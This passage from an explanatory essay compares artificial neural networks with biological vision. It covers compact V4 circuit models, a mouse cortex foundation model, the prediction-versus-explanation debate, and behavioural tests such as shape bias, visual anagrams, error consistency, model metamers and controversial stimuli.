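This filter also prefers small dots, though it has no corner detectors. An experiment based on the last row could separate the two circuits, since a small ring has the same four corner curves as a small dot and might well activate the corner circuit. But a more elaborate circuit could match the compact model on rings too, so at some point the only way to tell them apart is to look at the connections.

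Cowley and colleagues treat their circuit as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a dot-selective V4 neuron should receive excitation from neurons that respond to corner curves and inhibition from neurons that respond to large edges. Individual V1 and V2 neurons should also contribute, directly or through others, to V4 neurons with quite different preferences. Researchers could check both predictions by tracing connections between areas or by silencing the proposed inputs. If silencing the large-edge neurons did not make the V4 neuron respond more to large dots, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

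The neuron may also do things that the model leaves out. At a score of 0.55, 45% of the explainable variance is unexplained. Some of the recorded "neurons" were probably small groups of cells, so a circuit that reproduces their combined response may not exist in any single cell. The compact models also lack the feedback and recurrent connections found in V4, and they predict a spike count rather than a response over time. It would also help to know how often distillation and pruning produce the same dot circuit from different starting weights, because a circuit that appeared in only one run in five would be a poor guide to where an anatomist should look.

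### Inside a foundation model of mouse cortex

Other groups have built larger models instead. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that can then be adapted to new uses. In 2025, Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford created one for mouse visual cortex. Weiler describes it in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* as a digital twin trained on brain activity recorded while mice watched action films. It predicts how neurons will respond to videos it was not trained on. Most of the network is the same for every mouse, and only the final part, the readout, is trained separately for each one.

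In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied the units inside this model much as a physiologist studies cells. They showed it 88 moving stimuli, including drifting stripes and flowing patterns of dots, and recorded each unit's activation over time.

They then made two kinds of map. In one, every point is a stimulus, and two stimuli lie close together if they produce similar activity across all the units. In the other, every point is a unit, and two units lie close together if they respond similarly to all the stimuli. They compared these maps with ones made from recordings of the retina and V1 in living mice:

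| Part of the model | What the units do | Comparison with the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, ten convolutional layers | Separate the stimuli poorly at first; some units stay active for everything | The retina separates the stimuli well and has no such cells |
| Recurrent part, which carries information from one moment to the next | Separate the stimuli best; many prefer one direction of motion | Closest to V1 in how it separates the stimuli |
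| Readout | Form tight clusters, with nearly identical responses within each feature map | Responses vary more, even among retinal cells of one type |
| Output, the predicted neurons | Change gradually from one kind of response to another | Similar overall to V1, but with too many brief responses |

So the model's final output resembles V1 more than its intermediate steps do. Bertram and colleagues think the readout is accurate because it combines many specialised feature maps, which is not how they expect a brain to work. They call the model a "partial digital twin" and suggest adding recurrent connections to the early layers and restricting the features available to the readout.

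The comparison with the retina is a little unfair, since the model was meant to predict neurons in the cortex and its training did not require the first layers to behave like an eye. The result still matters because anyone who used the model to explain how V1 neurons get their preferences would be relying on those layers.

### Prediction and explanation

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did with text. Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it,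 and whether an explanation has to include the body.

Some evidence supports pursuing better prediction. Gokce and colleagues found that more brain data improved the models' match to the brain even where more training on photographs had stopped helping. They also proposed a way of fitting models to several subjects together, which improved the match with far fewer parameters.

Better prediction might be valuable even if nobody understands the model, because it could help patients by leading to better drugs or brain stimulation. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* points out that scientific theories are short partly because they have to fit in people's heads. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, for example, describes a neuron's spike with four variables. People can run such a theory in their minds, which gives them the feeling of understanding it, but an AI model doesn't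 have to be that short.

Researchers can also experiment on a model they cannot read. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) accepts that AI models were not built to explain the brain, but argues that researchers can learn from them by disturbing and changing them, much as biologists do with fruit flies. For example, researchers can train a language model further so that its internal activity becomes more like recorded brain activity.

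*Trading places*, in The Transmitter, argues instead that prediction cannot replace explanation, because good predictions can rest on correlations unrelated to the cause. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program might therefore predict from a patient's headaches that the drug is working. But treating the headaches with a painkiller would not bring the symptoms back, so the headaches do not explain why the symptoms improved. On this view, a causal explanation must still predict correctly after someone intervenes, and finding one requires measuring and manipulating the parts of the system.

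The experiments on controlling neurons, including those the Kempner Institute reported, fit this argument well because they distinguished between networks that had seemed equally good at prediction. But they change the image, not the brain's own circuits, so a network that passes them has met only part of the standard.

*Trading places* is just as sceptical about the usual ways of finding mechanisms. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of units. Ablation can attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and a simplified description that fits the original data can fail on new data. The dot detector may have this last problem, since the explanation of its six filters comes from drawn dots.

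Lillicrap and Kording doubt that trained networks have short explanations, and their doubt applies to these models too. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts them with Newton's laws, which its author could use to explain to a nephew why pulling in his arms makes him spin faster on a chair. The compact V4 models are the best evidence so far against Lillicrap and Kording's view, because they make it likely that many V4 neurons have a description thousands of times shorter than earlier models. But 12,000 numbers are still far more than four variables, and the part of the dot detector that can be explained in a paragraph covers only one of its preferences.

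The compact models also make prediction and explanation look less like strict alternatives. Without the ensemble's predictions, the small network scored 0.11, and a circuit read from such a poor model would hardly have been worth testing in a monkey. Prediction led to a specific hypothesis about the neuron's inputs that an anatomist can now check, though it did not explain the neuron.

Compression does not help answer the debate's other question, which is whether models of the brain should take the body into account. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that they should, because brains and bodies evolved together. The monkeys in the V4 study had to keep their eyes on a dot, whereas an animal looking around normally moves its eyes several times a second and chooses where to look next. A model fitted to the monkeys' recordings cannot have learned how this changes a V4 neuron's response.

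## Whether human-like behaviour shows human-like features

Anyone with a computer can compare how people and networks label the same pictures, without the animal recordings needed to fit a model to neurons. Several experiments have found that people and networks often detect different features even when they give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Ordinary photographs cannot reveal whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or by its fur, because cats have both. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They used style transfer, a method that adjusts an image until it meets two requirements inside a trained network. Its activations must match those of one picture, say a cat,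 position by position. Its texture statistics must match those of another picture, say a patch of elephant skin:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ × aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of feature maps i and j at one position, and the sum runs over all positions. G therefore records which features occur together but not where, so it captures an elephant's wrinkled grey skin without its outline.

A standard ResNet-50 labelled the resulting picture "Indian elephant", while people usually answer "cat" to such images. Geirhos and colleagues summarised the answers to 1,280 images with a score called shape bias:

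shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Another ResNet-50 was trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a random painting, so texture no longer helped to identify the object. This network had a shape bias of 81%, which looked like good evidence that it had learned shapes instead of textures.

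The score is a ratio, though, so it doesn't measure how often a network correctly names either the shape or the texture, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network can also raise its score just by getting worse at recognising textures.

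Many of the images are also poor. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues, agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. With all of ImageNet's labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Kim and colleagues therefore made separate pictures for each cue and measured how highly a network ranked the correct label. ResNet-50's texture preference fell from 0.77 on the old images to 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost no preference. The exact balance depends partly on their choice of ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

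A network may also prefer one cue when cues conflict without needing that cue to recognise objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into 36 squares and shuffled them, which breaks up small shapes. On the shuffled images, 20 people kept 76% of their accuracy, and a ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62%. The standard network therefore seems to rely heavily on small shapes, although the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture by the researchers' own measures, and shuffling adds false edges between the squares.

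A network whose answer matches an image's texture may still contain information about its shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cites earlier studies in which intermediate layers contained shape information that did not determine the final answer.

### The same pieces in a different order

A stricter test removes the competition between cues. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures generated from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces can form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts on average.

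| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The best networks came close to people. Training on painted textures and training for robustness both raised shape bias a great deal but barely changed the anagram score. Removing the background texture from the cue-conflict images raised shape bias about as much as training on painted textures did, without changing the networks.

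Doshi and colleagues then found that in the late layers of EVA-CLIP, which scored well, two different wolves produced more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In every layer of ResNet-50, which got 16.67% of pairs right, sharing pieces made activations more similar than sharing a category did. Across the networks, the anagram score correlated at 0.80 with how strongly the last layer grouped images by category. A behavioural test can therefore reveal something about internal responses if it rules out the easy alternatives. However, it shows only that a network uses the arrangement of parts, not that its units represent the arrangement as neurons do.

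### Counting shared mistakes

Error consistency compares people and networks image by image. It measures how often both are right or both are wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the earlier example, a person and a network each label 80 of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, on average, so the expected agreement is 0.68.

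| Mistakes on the same images | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 |

The measure counts a shared mistake whenever the person and the network both get an image wrong, even if the person calls a bear a dog and the network calls it an oven.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time. When accuracies differ, the highest possible κ falls, so a network can look less human simply because it is better at the task. If the network in the example were right on 95 images, and all five of its mistakes were among the person's 20, κ would be only 0.35.

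The measurements are also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed a comparison of 52 networks with people. People still agreed with one another more than with the networks, but many differences between networks were too small to be reliable. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images.

### A human-like score from a blur

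*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for people and several large networks. Most of the test images had distortions such as noise, and people saw each one for 200 milliseconds.

| | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |
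| Imagen | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 80% | 87% | 0.26 |

These networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the table may be a poor guide to the newest multimodal models.

Imagen is an image generator that can also classify. Other researchers suggested, based on its high scores, that learning to generate images makes a network more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues gave OpenCLIP slightly blurred pictures, its error consistency was higher than Imagen's and its shape bias reached a human level.

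Blurring the images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 60% to 96% without changing its weights, so the score can't be a measure of its learned features alone. Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because the eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail, especially when an image appears briefly. If so, OpenCLIP already had features that could support human-like answers, and in the original comparison it received details that people could not use. This explanation is reasonable, but it does not show that people use the same features.

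### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Another way to compare features is to look at which differences in the input don't affect a system. The three-by-three edge detector from the start gives an activation of 1.9 for three rows of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. It gives the same activation for three rows of 0, 1 and 0.8, because the middle column has zero weight and only the difference between the outer columns matters. Any later part of a network that depended only on this unit would respond identically to both patches.

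Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such images in whole networks. They call them model metamers, after the physically different colours that people cannot tell apart. The computer starts from noise and changes the pixels to minimise

‖z(x) − z(x₀)‖ ÷ ‖z(x₀)‖

where x₀ is a photograph, x is the new image and z lists all the activations in one layer. Unlike feature visualisation, this procedure copies every activation in the layer. If the match is close, all later layers match too, and the network gives the same label.

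People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance for the deepest layers of all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. Many of these images looked like noise. Five of the ten networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at the time on a benchmark for predicting neurons' responses, so even networks with good scores produced metamers that people could barely recognise.

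Other networks also often failed to recognise a network's metamers, and the metamers they recognised best were usually those that people recognised best. If all networks ignored the same things, they would recognise one another's metamers even when people could not. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some things that other networks do not, as well as those that the task requires it to ignore. This is probably because networks are trained only on photographs or altered versions of them, so training has little effect on which noise-like images produce the same activations.

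Training on painted textures did not make metamers easier to recognise, despite its large effect on shape bias. Metamers also remained hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels. Networks trained to be robust to deceptive changes had more recognisable metamers, though people still could not fully recognise the metamers from their late layers. Robustness itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because two versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one with filters modelled on V1 had less recognisable metamers than the one that blurred its feature maps before shrinking them.

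The test can show that a network differs from human vision, but it can't prove that the two match. People might recognise every metamer of a network even if the network lacks some of the tolerance of human vision, for instance to unusual viewpoints.

### Images on which networks disagree

If several networks label nearly every handwritten digit correctly, ordinary digits cannot show which network is most like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, computed images on which two networks give different answers. To find an image that network A labels 7 and network B labels 3, the computer maximises

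min[p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)]

Here p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.8. A high score therefore requires all four conditions to hold. At least one network must then be wrong about what people see, and both may be.

Golan and colleagues compared nine networks on 720 such images and 100 ordinary digits, which 30 people rated for the presence of each digit. Pairs of networks trained only to assign labels often confidently identified different digits in images that people found meaningless. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and labels a new image by how well each digit could account for it, matched people's ratings best overall. In a second experiment, with small photographs and 60 people, a network trained both to label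 images and to model them did best. However, no network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did, and the best models overall were not the best on ordinary images.

The method has since spread beyond digits. In August 2026 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues published a review of it, and he explained its purpose in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). He said that models that perform equally well on natural images may do so by entirely different computations, so experimenters need images for which the models predict different human responses. The main difficulty is the number of possible disagreements. With ImageNet's thousand categories, a single pair of networks has 999,000, so researchers have to choose a sample. Also, a network that predicts human responses better than all the others tested may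 still predict them poorly.

### Do benchmarks test hypotheses?

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue more broadly in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that benchmarks score networks on how well they predict responses to image sets that don't vary one property while holding the others fixed. A network can then predict well for the wrong reason. In an earlier example from Golan and colleagues, owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera left. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to start from hypotheses about human vision and test networks with controlled experiments, as psychologists do. They review many psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce.

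The journal published replies alongside the article. Golan, Kriegeskorte and others answered that neural networks are a language for stating many different hypotheses, so the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others defended shared benchmarks, arguing that a theory of vision has to work on actual images and that psychologists can add their own experiments to the tests applied to every model.

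The evidence from metamers supports Bowers and colleagues' warning about high prediction scores. It also supports the replies, because the same experiment distinguished ordinary networks from robust ones and so gave model builders something to improve. The two sides disagree more about how much weight to give the existing scores than about which experiments to run.

After watching steady motion, people see a stationary object as slightly displaced in the opposite direction. In a York University experiment, recordings from macaque IT showed a shift in the direction people reported, but the positions represented in standard networks did not move, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). This is unsurprising for a network that processes each image separately and keeps no trace of the previous one. But the controlled test identifies a missing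 mechanism, which a low score on a collection of photographs would not.

### Training networks to be more like people

Researchers can train networks towards human judgements if the networks do not become human-like by themselves. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with a large set of judgements in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. They adjusted one model to fit these judgements, used it to produce similar judgements for many more images, and trained other networks on those. The trained networks agreed better with people about which things are alike, from broad categories to fine distinctions, and generalised better to new tasks.

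This kind of training directly changes which images produce similar activations inside the network. But rotating the axes of the activation space doesn't change those similarities, so a network's agreement with people about which image is the odd one out is not evidence that its single units resemble neurons.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, changed the training goal instead. Discriminative training rewards a network for the right label, and generative training rewards it for assigning high probability to real images. They used a type of network that can do both, and gave it the combined goal

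α × generative goal + (1 − α) × discriminative goal

after rescaling the two so that neither dominated. They trained 11 versions with α from 0 to 1 and the same architecture and data, then compared them with people on six benchmarks. The closest match was always at an intermediate value. It was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an image as people, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for being uncertain about the same images. The best mixed networks had a shape bias of nearly 0.7, well above a standard ResNet-50 but still far below people.

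The failure of purely generative training on some of these benchmarks is not very informative, because a network that has never learned labels can't be expected to name objects. The results for gloss and the similarity of image patches are more informative. They suggest that the training goal matters even when nothing else differs, which earlier comparisons, such as those with Imagen, could not establish.

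### Behaviour and neurons together

Most of these studies did not check whether networks with more human-like behaviour also matched neural responses better. Wolff and colleagues left how blurring affects neural prediction for future work, because the standard benchmark resizes images in a way that conflicts with their filter. Chang Ortega and colleagues also list neural responses as a next step.

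Studies that measured both behaviour and features have had mixed results. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable without improving its predictions of neurons. Robust training made metamers more recognisable, and robust networks also controlled monkey neurons better, but behavioural tests of these networks give conflicting results. Their shape bias rises on cue-conflict images, but their anagram scores hardly change, and Kim and colleagues found no significant shift towards shape when they tested the cues separately.

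In 2023 Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of photographs that people had marked as useful for recognising the object. In at least this case, accuracy on ImageNet and the ability to predict the responses of neurons in macaque IT improved together, without the usual trade-off. The method may have helped because it used information about where people look for evidence as well as their final answers. A good next experiment would be to make metamers from those networks, since they could predict neurons better and still ignore things that people notice.
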